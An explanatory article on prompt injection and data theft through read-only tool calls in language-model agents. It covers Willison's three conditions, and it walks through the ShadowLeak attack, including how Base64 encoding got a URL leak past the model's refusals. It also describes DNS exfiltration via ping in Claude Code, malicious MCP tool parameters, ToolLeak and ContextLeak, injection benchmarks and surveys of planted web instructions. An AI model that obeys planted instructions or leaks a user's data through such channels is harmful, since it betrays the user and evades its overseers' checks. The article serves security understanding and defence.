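# Read-only tool calls as routes for prompt injection and data theft in language-model agents

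## What a read-only tool call does, and who can see it

A large language model is a program that produces text. On its own, it cannot open a web page, look in a mailbox or save a file. Developers build a language-model agent by giving the model tools, which are pieces of ordinary software that the model can call, and running the two together until a task is done. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) crowdsourced 211 definitions of "agent" and, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on one in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

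A read-only tool call is meant to fetch information and leave the system it addresses unchanged. Most people see at once why an agent should ask before it sends an email, deletes a file or updates a customer record, but many permission systems let read-only calls run without asking anybody. These calls can still cause security problems, even when the agent changes nothing. The text that comes back may contain instructions that an outsider planted, which the model then follows as though the user had given them (prompt injection). The request itself may also carry private data to somebody who has no right to it (exfiltration).

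### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes how tool calls work. The model writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, and then stops. It never runs the tool itself. The developer's application extracts the arguments, runs the operation (such as a database query or file read) and sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the tool call and the result. This cycle repeats until the model responds with something other than a tool call, usually a finished reply to the user.

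All the text in such a request is the model's context, which the model uses to choose the next step. The context grows with each turn of the loop, and the text from earlier steps serves as the agent's short-term memory. A web page the agent fetched at its second step is normally still in the context at its ninth, alongside the user's instructions and any emails or files the agent has read in between.

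Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetch, on its own servers. It passes the results to the model, sometimes over several rounds of calls, before the developer's application gets any response. The application therefore usually learns which URLs the agent visited only after the visits. In that case, the developer cannot check a URL before the request is sent and must rely on whatever checks the provider runs.

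### One web fetch from start to finish

Suppose a user gives an agent the URL of an online article and asks for its main point. The model writes a tool call to fetch the page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents the tool that Claude models use for this. The call consists of the name "web_fetch" and one required argument, the URL, which the model writes as text. A URL names a host (the site) and a path (the page), and it can end in a query, which is a question mark followed by named values. Search boxes use queries to pass on the words that somebody typed. Unless a rule prevents it, the model can put any text in its context into any of these parts.

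Software then looks up the URL's host name in the Domain Name System (DNS), connects to the machine at that address, and sends a request containing the full path and query. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers on the network from reading the path and query, but the site can still read them because it needs them to answer the request.

Most web servers add an entry to an access log at the end of every response, whatever the kind of request. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022) note this in *HTTP Semantics*, the current internet standard for HTTP, the web's request protocol. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that sites commonly log the full URLs that visitors request. An attacker who tricks a model into loading a URL with private data in it, from a site the attacker runs, can therefore read that data in the site's log.

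Finally, Anthropic's tool adds a block to the context containing the page's URL, title, retrieval time and text. An average page of 10 kilobytes takes up about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, while a research paper in PDF can take up 125,000. The model then reads the article and writes its answer.

A web fetch moves data between the user's side and the outside world twice, out in the request and in with the result. The request can carry much less than the result. In early 2026, Anthropic's fetch tool rejected any URL longer than 250 characters but set no such tight limit on what came back. Still, 250 characters is enough for a name, a home address and a password, and an agent that makes twenty fetches can send twenty times as much.

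A request can also send data out when the model gets nothing useful back. If the page does not exist, the agent gets only an error message, but the server has answered the request and so has probably logged it. The attacker may therefore have received the data even though the fetch failed for the user. Similarly, when a chat window loads a picture in the background, the request goes out but the model never sees the response.

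In the reverse case, a read brings text in and sends nothing to the site. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting for cautious users, works this way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the agent browses only cached content (stored copies), and no live request leaves the network that OpenAI controls. This prevents data from leaving through browsing. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says a planted instruction can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and distort the answer.

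### The observers

An observer is any party who can see that a call took place or what its arguments were. For a web fetch, the observers include whoever runs the site and the directory service that resolves the host's name. The company that executes the fetch sees the whole URL. Companies often route traffic through intermediaries such as proxies, and Fielding and colleagues warn that an intermediary's logs often hold a history of one person's requests across many sites. They also say to keep secrets out of URLs because "URIs are intended to be shared, not secured" (URI is a broader term that includes URLs). Software shows URLs on screens, stores them in bookmarks and writes them to logs where third parties may find them.

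Contracts do not cover everyone who can see a tool call. Anthropic's basic web fetch tool qualifies for Zero Data Retention, an arrangement the company offers some customers. But according to the documentation, a site's publisher may keep any parameters in the URLs that Claude fetches.

Tool operators can also observe a call, because they receive its arguments. Many agents use tools that strangers have written and published in online directories. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker publishes a malicious tool, the agent selects it during ordinary work and fills in the arguments from its context, and the tool's code forwards them to the attacker. The attacker can first test the tool on a private copy of the same agent, with invented users, to see whether the agent picks it and what data it supplies. Such a tool could be presented as a simple lookup, so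 the user would see only a read while the arguments leaked the data.

### What "read-only" promises

The idea that reads are harmless is much older than agents, and HTTP has a careful formulation of it. Every HTTP request names a method. GET retrieves a page, POST submits something for processing, and DELETE asks for a removal. Fielding and colleagues call a method "safe" if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", which means that the client, the program making the request, neither asks for nor expects any change of state on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe by this definition.

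The definition covers only what the client requests, so a safe request can still have side effects. A server may log the request, and the log may fill the disk and crash the server. Clicking an advertisement is also a safe request, though it usually costs the advertiser money. Under this definition, the client cannot be held responsible for either effect because it did not request it. Fielding and colleagues also discuss sites that delete a page when someone visits a certain address. They make the site's owner responsible for preventing this, so a client relies on the owner's good design even for the property that "safe" describes.

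HTTP distinguishes safe methods from unsafe ones so that automatic programs can roam the web without doing damage. These include crawlers that index pages for search engines and browsers that load a page before the user clicks on it. Fielding and colleagues also intended the distinction to let software restrict the *unsafe* methods when it handles untrusted content. That rule is sensible for a crawler, which holds no secrets and mostly follows addresses it found on public pages. But an agent may have just read its user's mail, and it can write an address that nobody has ever published. The rule leaves GET available to the agent on the assumption that the program has no secrets to leak.

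HTTP's authors saw part of this problem in the case of web forms. A form that uses GET places whatever the user typed into the URL, where logs and screens expose it, and for sensitive fields they note that designers often prefer POST, which carries the data in the body of the request. They remark that this means using an unsafe method for what would otherwise be a safe request. Here the method that promises less about changing the server is the better one for keeping a secret from third parties. (It is no help if the server itself belongs to the thief, who receives the body as readily as the URL.)

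### State change, confidentiality and integrity

A tool call has three separate properties: whether it changes the system it addresses (state change), who learns something because of it (confidentiality), and who can influence what happens next (integrity). A promise that a call is read-only covers only the first, even when the promise is honest. The same is true of the read-only labels that tool makers can attach under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

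Reads that look alike to a permission system differ a great deal on the second and third properties.

| What the agent reads | Does it change the system? | Who learns the arguments? | Who could have written the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file the user wrote, on the user's own computer | No | No outsider | The user |
| The user's inbox | No | The mail provider, which already holds the mail | Anyone who can send the user an email |
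| A public web page | No, apart from a log entry | The site's operator and anyone with access to the logs | The site's operator and anyone who can post there |
| A lookup through a stranger's tool | Not as far as the user can tell | The tool's operator | The tool's operator and its sources |

The first two rows are local reads, which access the user's own data with arguments no outsider can see. The last two are external reads, which send requests to a party the user doesn't control. Searching the inbox leaks nothing, so its confidentiality risk is like the private file's, but the inbox's contents come from strangers, so its integrity risk is like the web page's.

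### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some means of communicating with the outside. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content. The model may follow them because it receives its user's instructions and the document as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell whose instructions are whose. The agent can then send the private data to the attacker. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the attack, at least in this form.

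As evidence, Willison listed seventeen vulnerabilities reported between April 2023 and June 2025 in working products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the path by which data left. He has since written, in his posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", that this path is generally the easiest of the three elements to remove, because an agent without private data or outside content is much less useful.

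One case on the list involved GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Its official agent tools could read public comments that an attacker might have written, open private code, and publish the result in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. Publishing is a write, so a permission system that stops for writes might catch it. That system would not catch a web fetch, which is read-only. Yet a web fetch supplies two of the three conditions by itself, because the page it brings back is untrusted content and the URL it sends is outside communication. Anthropic's documentation warns against enabling web fetch where Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data.

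The missing condition may already be present in an ordinary chat. Willison (2026) made this point about Claude, whose chat application keeps memories of past conversations and can fetch web pages. The researcher Ayush Paul had shown that a web page could make Claude reveal the user's name, home city and employer through the fetch tool alone. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

The second condition is less dangerous than it was when Willison wrote his essay. The testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against Anthropic's coding agent, running recent models with automatic approval, and none succeeded. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published it in August 2026. Willison welcomed the result and asked for more independent confirmation, since an attacker can also hide malicious code in a software package that the agent has an ordinary reason to install.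 Resistance to planted text is useful, but it depends on the model's behavior and isn't guaranteed, and the agent can still send data out.

A permission system that judges calls one at a time will not detect when the three conditions are met together. Suppose an agent reads the inbox and then fetches a web page. Both calls are reads, so a check for changes will correctly find none, but the fetch may have put a line from the user's mail in an outsider's server log.

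## How the result of a read brings in an attacker's instructions

When an agent puts a line of its user's mail into a web address, it is often following an outsider's instruction. The instruction usually reached the agent in the result of an earlier read.

Suppose a stranger emails a user and addresses the last paragraph to the user's AI agent. The paragraph has no effect until the user asks the agent to summarize new mail. The agent then calls its mail tool, which returns the text of every new message, including the stranger's. The application adds this text to the context as a tool result and sends the whole context back to the model. The user's request and the stranger's paragraph are now in the same sequence of text. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, the stranger can direct the agent's next tool call.

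Anyone who knows a user's email address can send instructions to an agent that reads the user's inbox. Applications label tool results, and developers train models to give them less authority than the user's messages, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the model enforces. Language models have no equivalent of the separation that protects databases from a similar attack. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command.

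A model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a tool result, because the user's task often requires following some of them. For example, a user may ask an agent to fix the bug described in a ticket or to install a program by following its README. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to.

Salt Labs, a security research group, tested an email attack on Manus, a commercial agent, through its Gmail connection. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus began to carry out instructions hidden in a message and stopped only because a security check flagged the action as dangerous. When the researchers disguised the instructions with an unusual encoding, Manus ran the code and warned the user afterwards. The company has since patched the flaw.

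### Who can write what a read returns

How far an agent should trust a result depends on who could have written it. The table lists common reads, roughly in order of how easily an outsider could write to their sources, starting with the easiest.

| What the agent reads | Who can put text there | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages found by searching | Site owners, commenters, advertisers | A website or a comment box |
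| The user's inbox | Any sender | The user's email address |
| The user's calendar | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | Usually the same email address |
| A public project's issue tracker | Anyone registered on the site | A free account |
| Support tickets in a company's database | Customers and anyone else who writes in | The contact form |
| Shared documents | Everyone with editing or commenting rights | An invitation, an open link, or a document to send |
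| Files on the user's computer | The user, and the authors of anything the user downloaded | A file the user chooses to download |

An agent often chooses which web pages it reads, and a page can have many authors. Anthropic says that any page, embedded document, advertisement or dynamically loaded script could carry malicious instructions. A reputable newspaper's site can therefore deliver text that the newspaper did not write.

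The inbox is easier to misjudge because people think of it as their own data. Its password restricts who can read the mail, but people the owner has never met can still send messages to it. When a mail tool checks the user's login, it confirms that the agent may see the messages, not that the agent should act on them. Limiting the agent to mail from known contacts helps somewhat, though a contact can forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account. The exposure is already common. According to a 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, cited by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 27% to their calendars.

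A calendar invitation, like an email, contains text written by its sender, in this case a title and a description. In August 2025, researchers used Google Calendar invitations to make an AI assistant open the windows and turn on the boiler in a real apartment, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not something "you 'solve' and move on", and that an attack may work without any direct input from the user.

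Issue trackers and support databases can contain an attacker's instructions even though they look like internal systems. A company's staff may run the database, and only its agent may be able to query it, but the message field in each ticket holds whatever a customer typed. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected planted instructions from across the public web and found that those meant to steal data or trigger commands mainly targeted customer-support agents, which often have access to customer records and internal software.

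The risk from a document depends on where it came from, even if it is now stored internally. For example, an outside applicant wrote the résumé in a company's hiring folder. Search Engine Journal cites a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés that found hidden instructions to AI systems in roughly 1% of them. In July 2026, a man suing a medical practice in Connecticut placed instructions in three-point white type throughout a court filing, asking any AI model that processed the filing to agree with it, and the court sanctioned him.

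Local files come last because an outsider needs the user's cooperation to get text onto the disk. Programmers routinely give it when they download somebody else's project or install a software package, which copies strangers' files onto the computer. An agent that works in the folder containing those files will read them, including any instructions an outsider has put there.

### Text that nobody asked for

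A web page contains more text than a person sees. Before the page itself, the server sends headers, which are lines of technical information that browsers don't display. The page's code can also contain comments, descriptions for search engines and text styled to be invisible. To measure how often this material carries instructions for AI systems, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for thousands of telltale phrases. They added results from two services that scan the internet, then checked the matches to exclude pages that merely discuss prompt injection. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages, and 87% were invisible to a person viewing the page.

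About half of the planted instructions were in headers. Many of those probably never reach a model, since fetch tools often pass on much less than the server sends. Anthropic's tool, for example, returns a page's title and text but not its headers. Page titles and other metadata held only 221 of the instructions, but software passes this kind of text along automatically.

An agent can receive text from a page it never opened, and link previews are the main example. When somebody pastes a link into a chat, the chat software often fetches the page and displays its title, description and picture. The page's owner writes the title and description in standard metadata fields, where Khodayari and colleagues found many planted instructions. If an agent takes part in the chat, the preview can enter its context even though neither the user nor the model decided to open the page. A permission check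 on the model's tool calls won't stop this, because the model made no call. Search results also bring in titles and extracts from pages the agent may never open.

The way software prepares a page for the model also affects the risk. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models, most of them open-source, 100 pages with different planted instructions and asked for a summary of each. They presented every page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction 3.9% of the time when the page was stripped down to plain text, against 1.1% when its code was intact. Small models followed it most often, at 8.0% on plain text. The code probably helps models tell which text the page's author hid. Without the code, a sentence in white one-pixel type looks the same as a sentence in the article.

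Keeping the code made the input too long for some models, and about a fifth of the runs that kept it ended in errors. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore just failure to produce a summary. In six runs across the whole experiment, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway, so a warning in the agent's answer doesn't prove that the attack failed.

A site can go further and send agents a different page altogether, a practice called cloaking. A web request usually reveals something about the program that made it, such as its name or network, and the server can use this to recognize AI agents. It then sends them a page with planted instructions and sends everyone else a harmless one. A user who opens the link to check what the agent read will find nothing wrong, and neither will a researcher whose request doesn't look like an agent's. Khodayari and colleagues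 name cloaking as a gap in their data, because the archive they searched comes from an ordinary crawler. In January 2026 they reloaded pages that had instructions in the page body, and about a third of those instructions were gone. They note that site owners may have edited the pages or may have served automated browsers something different.

### How one read steers later calls

Text planted in the result of a read stays in the context from one turn to the next, so it can influence every later call the model writes until the session ends or the application removes it.

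A planted instruction can take effect several steps after the agent reads it. An agent that reads one at its second step may have nothing worth stealing yet. If it opens a payroll file at its ninth step, the instruction is still in the context, and the attacker may have worded it to apply to whatever the agent finds. Reading the payroll file is legitimate because the user asked for it. The web fetch that follows may resemble dozens of others, but the text from step two makes this fetch dangerous.

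Planted text can also affect the agent's answer without another tool call, as when text in a résumé leads a hiring tool to recommend the applicant. It can also outlast the session if the assistant keeps a memory of past conversations. In February 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft found that 31 companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants remember them. An assistant that stored such an instruction could favor the company weeks later, in a conversation about something else.

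### How often current models follow planted text

Newer models resist planted instructions far better than those of 2025. The strongest single result comes from an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the firm prepared 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as a success if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. The firm tested Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where software scans tool results for planted instructions and a classifier reviews the agent's tool calls. Without those safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

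The same attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on, and 19.03% of the time with full access. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published, which could change the first figure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released in September with OpenAI's next flagship model, gives the model's success rate in resisting indirect prompt injection as 99.79%, up from 96.23%. Failures therefore fell from about one in 27 attacks to about one in 480. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, which it also uses to train its models, so other people's attacks may succeed more often. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score too close to perfect on them.

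The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

An attacker can usually try again, so the first-try success rate badly understates what a persistent attacker could achieve. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, 4.7% of attacks worked on the first try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each try independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success after n tries would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ, which is 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, probably because every attempt failed in some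 scenarios.

The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the agent's environment, so a rate measured for one kind of tool shouldn't be applied to another. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

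A fixed set of attacks can show that one model resists better than another, or that an update has not made a model worse, but it can't show that attacks no longer work. If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, or 0.4% for 720 trials. But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and runs of the same scenario are likely to end the same way. Counting each scenario once gives an upper limit of about 4%, and even this covers only attacks similar to the ones in the set.

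Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models it compared. None of the compared models therefore faced attacks tuned against it, but a real attacker can tune against the model the victim uses. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article, argues that only attackers who adapt in this way provide a meaningful test. It cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers got past all 12 defenses they examined. That result is a good reason to distrust a defense tested only against a fixed list of attacks, although it doesn't measure how current models would fare. In July 2026 an outside researcher, veganmosfet (2026), in *[UPDATE] The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 and Gpt-5.6-Sol*, got both models to run untrusted code with approvals switched off.

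### What attackers did in 2026

In April 2026, Google published a survey of planted instructions it had found in a large web archive. Some were pranks, such as hidden text telling assistants to change their tone. Others tried to promote a business in AI answers or to keep AI systems away, and one site lured them to a page that streams text without end. Only a few tried to steal data, and those were crude.

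Khodayari and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of their 15,387 instructions, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce gibberish, and 4,093 were meant to protect the site's content or personal information from reuse. Only 13 were meant to obtain data such as secrets or the system's own instructions. Site operators had written about four in five of the instructions in the main archive. For now, an agent browsing the web is much more likely to encounter a site owner's defense against scrapers than an attempt to steal data, and the more likely harm is a useless answer.

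These surveys don't cover the channels where theft would be most rewarding. Google's archive omits pages behind a login and most social media, and no public archive contains people's email, calendars or support tickets. A web survey would therefore miss an attack emailed to a single company, so a low count of theft attempts on public pages is weak evidence of how common they are in inboxes.

Google's count of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on multiple domains, which its researchers took as a sign of "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation".

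In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found live sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts, found in March, that contained hidden instructions meant to mislead the company's AI-based detection systems.

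Attackers also plant instructions in the tools themselves. Ox Security, a software security company, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. The components included Model Context Protocol tool servers and agent skills, which are packaged instructions that teach an agent a task. Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's own description) in 22% of the servers and 26% of the skills it had flagged as suspicious. An agent can read such text before it makes its first call. Checking a tool for later changes would often have missed the problem, because 82% of the flagged servers were malicious in the first version Ox saw.

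## How the arguments of a read carry data out

An attacker who plants text to make an agent steal data still needs a way to get the data out. A read-only call can provide one, because the model writes the call's arguments and another party receives them.

### What a leak needs

A call can leak private data to an attacker when the data is in the agent's context, the call has an argument the model can fill freely, and the attacker sees that argument or gets it from someone who does. If any of these conditions is missing, the call can't leak the data in this way, even if the model obeys every planted instruction.

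A planted instruction can tell the agent to open a private file and then send its contents, so the private data doesn't have to be in the context from the start.

Some tools let the model fill an argument more freely than others. If a weather tool accepts any text as the name of a city, the model can write a password there. If another of its arguments accepts only "Celsius" or "Fahrenheit", that argument can reveal only which of the two the model picked. The conditions for the attack in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) include a required field that can carry useful text and agent software that fails to remove secrets from the argument before sending it.

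Willison's three conditions describe a whole attack, including the untrusted content that starts it, but data can leak without planted instructions. If a tool's form has a "background" field, an agent may put private details there because it is trying to fill in the form properly.

### Carriers and their observers

| Where the data travels | Who receives it | When it reaches an attacker |
|---|---|---|
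| The path or query of a URL | The site's operator | The attacker runs the site or can read its logs |
| A host name | The operators of the DNS servers that look it up, and the site's operator if a connection follows | The attacker owns the domain |
| A search query | The search provider | The provider passes it on, or the attacker runs the search tool |
| An argument to a third-party tool | The tool's operator | The operator is the attacker, or the attacker has broken into the operator's systems |

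A host name can carry data in its subdomain, the part before the registered name. Whoever registers example.com chooses the server that answers lookups for every name ending in example.com. Suppose a program looks up a name that begins with a stolen password and ends in an attacker's domain. Nobody has looked up that name before, so the user's DNS service has no stored answer and forwards the lookup, including the password, to the attacker's server. That server can record the password and reply that no such machine exists.

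The data leaks during the host name lookup, before any web connection, so a rule that controls only web traffic wouldn't stop it. Each part of a host name can hold up to 63 characters and the whole name about 250, which is enough for most passwords and keys. Longer data needs several lookups.

A search query discloses its contents to the search provider, which may break a company's rules if the query names a client or a patient. An attacker who wrote the planted text normally learns nothing from the query, but might if the search service also fetches web addresses that people submit to it. One of the 2026 attacks on Microsoft's Copilot used Bing in this way.

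### ShadowLeak

*ShadowLeak* (2025), by the network security company Radware, describes an attack that put stolen data into a URL. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail so that it reads their mail as well as the web. OpenAI has fixed the vulnerability.

The attacker sends the victim an email that looks like routine business from a human resources department. The email contains instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox, then open a supposed company lookup page with those details in the URL. The victim may never see these instructions, because the text can be tiny or white on a white background. The attacker runs the server behind the page.

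The attack runs only when the user asks Deep Research for a report on the day's mail. The agent then reads the genuine HR email and the attacker's email in the same task, writes the URL and opens it. It doesn't ask for confirmation, and nothing on the screen shows the request.

The researchers needed several attempts to make this work. ChatGPT refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when they presented the request as the user's own wish. Later it went along with the story but treated the address as suspicious, and searched the web for the URL instead of opening it. That query would have reached the search provider but not the attacker. The researchers asked the agent which tools it had, learned that one opened pages directly, and named it in the email. Some requests then went through, and more did once the email told the agent to keep trying,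 because OpenAI's restrictions didn't block the address every time.

Even then, the agent would not put the personal details into the URL as plain text. The researchers got past this by telling it to convert the details to Base64 first, which they described as a security measure. Base64 is a standard way of writing any data with 64 ordinary characters, and anybody can reverse it without a key. With this change, the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests.

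Radware's explanation is that the model encoded the secret before passing the call to the software that opens pages, so that software received a string that looked meaningless. The researchers inferred this from outside, since only OpenAI knows what its software checked. Whatever the exact reason, the model sent a secret in encoded form that it would not send in plain text.

Many companies monitor their employees' web traffic, and some block connections to unknown sites. The request to the attacker's server left from OpenAI's servers and never crossed the company's network, so such a company would have seen an ordinary ChatGPT session, and its logs would not have recorded the theft. Earlier attacks on assistants had sent data from the user's browser, usually by making it load an image, and vendors had often limited which sites those images could come from. Radware found no comparable limit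 on the pages that Deep Research could open directly.

The researchers reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. It also stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a URL, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. One of the researchers later got around that rule with ZombieAgent, an attack that uses only fixed URLs.

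Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak only through Gmail, but expects the same method to work through any connected service that brings in outside text, such as shared documents, calendar invitations or GitHub issues. This seems likely, because the data leaves by the same route whichever service the planted text comes from.

### Lookup commands that Claude Code approved

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's own computer. In early 2025 it asked before running most commands, but it read project files and ran commands on a preapproved list without asking. *Claude Code*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains how data could leak through the commands on that list.

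Rehberger noticed that the agent never asked before running "whoami", a command that prints the user's account name. He searched the program's code for that word and found the full list of commands the agent runs without asking. He gave the list to Claude and asked which commands an attacker could abuse. Claude picked out ping, nslookup, host and dig, which people use to check whether a machine responds or what address a name has. Each of these commands takes a host name as an argument and looks it up, without altering files.

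In Rehberger's demonstration, text planted in a source file made the agent read an API key (a password that programs use) from the project's settings. The agent put the key at the front of a host name in a domain he controlled and ran ping on that name. Ping looked up the name, which sent the key to his server, and the developer saw no request for approval.

Claude had refused his more direct wordings. It also refused to contact domains that security testers commonly use, but it accepted an ordinary domain it had no reason to recognize. A real attacker would use an ordinary domain too, so refusing the testers' domains offered little protection.

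Rehberger reported the problem on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 6 June in version 1.0.4. MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), the entry for CVE-2025-55284 in the public catalogue of software flaws, attributes the problem to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". It adds that Anthropic has since forced users of the affected versions to update.

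The entry rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10. It scores the effect on confidentiality as high and the effects on integrity and availability as none, so the whole score comes from what an outsider could learn. A list that sorts commands by the damage they can do to a computer would allow all four.

### Tools that ask for the context

An attacker who runs a tool doesn't need the agent to write a URL, because the tool receives its arguments directly. The attacker also chooses which arguments the tool takes. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's author names each parameter and describes what the tool does, and the model reads these names and descriptions when it writes a call.

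Pearcy (2025), in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, showed that even a simple tool can carry data out. Pearcy's team at the security company HiddenLayer built a tool that adds two numbers and gave it an extra parameter, named after the information they wanted. When Claude's desktop application, running Sonnet 3.7, called the tool, the model filled the extra parameter from its context. By changing the parameter's name, the researchers obtained the conversation so far, the list of installed tools, the model's reasoning and its system prompt, the standing instructions from the application's maker.

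Two more parameters returned the inputs and outputs of every earlier tool call in the session, including calls to tools from other developers. One developer's calculator could therefore collect what another developer's mail tool had returned. In one test, the tool's code forwarded the parameters to an outside website. HiddenLayer gave no success rates and noted that the application didn't always respond in the same way, so the experiment shows only that the leak is possible.

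Xie and colleagues measured a similar leak, which they call ToolLeak, in six coding agents, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Their malicious tool had a parameter for the agent to fill in with its system prompt, and they compared this attack with nine that request the prompt in the chat. They explain that it works because models have learned to refuse when asked to reveal their instructions, but treat the same request as routine form-filling when it appears as a parameter.

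In simulated versions of the six agents, the text that ToolLeak extracted scored between 0.89 and 0.96 for similarity in meaning to a leaked copy of the real prompt, where 1 is a perfect match. No chat attack scored above 0.70. In the real products, ToolLeak recovered the most text in 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model. The researchers kept the best of ten tries for each combination, so the result doesn't show how often a single call leaks. They had no official prompts to compare against, so they measured completeness against the pooled text that all the attacks had recovered.

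Some of the exceptions suggest that model makers can reduce this leak. In four of the five agents that offered GPT-5, the model revealed nothing to any attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in Copilot, ToolLeak recovered 13% of the pooled text, while a request in the chat recovered 87%. The researchers think Google filters Gemini's tool arguments more strictly than its chat replies.

In these tests an attacker has already persuaded the agent to call the tool. *ContextLeak* examines whether an attacker can get an agent both to choose a tool and to fill its arguments with data from the agent's context. The study used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach a small language model to write tool names and descriptions. Each attempt earned one point if a test agent selected the tool, and up to one more depending on how closely the arguments matched the agent's context. Training used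 800 invented users, and testing used 200 others.

| Agent's model | How often the agent chose the malicious tool | What leaked when it did |
|---|---|---|
| The open model used in training | 92% | The user's request, almost word for word |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | The same |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | The same, with slightly more errors |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | The same |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Claude Code | 22% | Most of the targeted text |

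The first four rows come from simulated agents that mostly had three to five legitimate tools to choose from. The last row comes from a real product, where the malicious tool was one of 20, and is probably the better guide to everyday risk. That tool was also of a different kind, claiming to provide memory. A real memory tool needs to see the conversation, so the agent's choice was often reasonable given what it knew. The call was harmful because of who operated the tool, which the agent could not check.

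Four security scanners, including one built for the Model Context Protocol, missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious tools in *ContextLeak*. Xie and colleagues got a similar result when they ran their tool's description through two scanners. Most scanners look for text that gives the model orders, whereas the descriptions of these tools present the private information as something the tool needs to work properly.

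Pearcy suggests that applications refuse to run any tool that has parameters it never uses. This would catch carelessly written tools, but a malicious tool uses its extra parameters by sending them to the attacker. And if the tool runs on the attacker's server, the application can't inspect its code.

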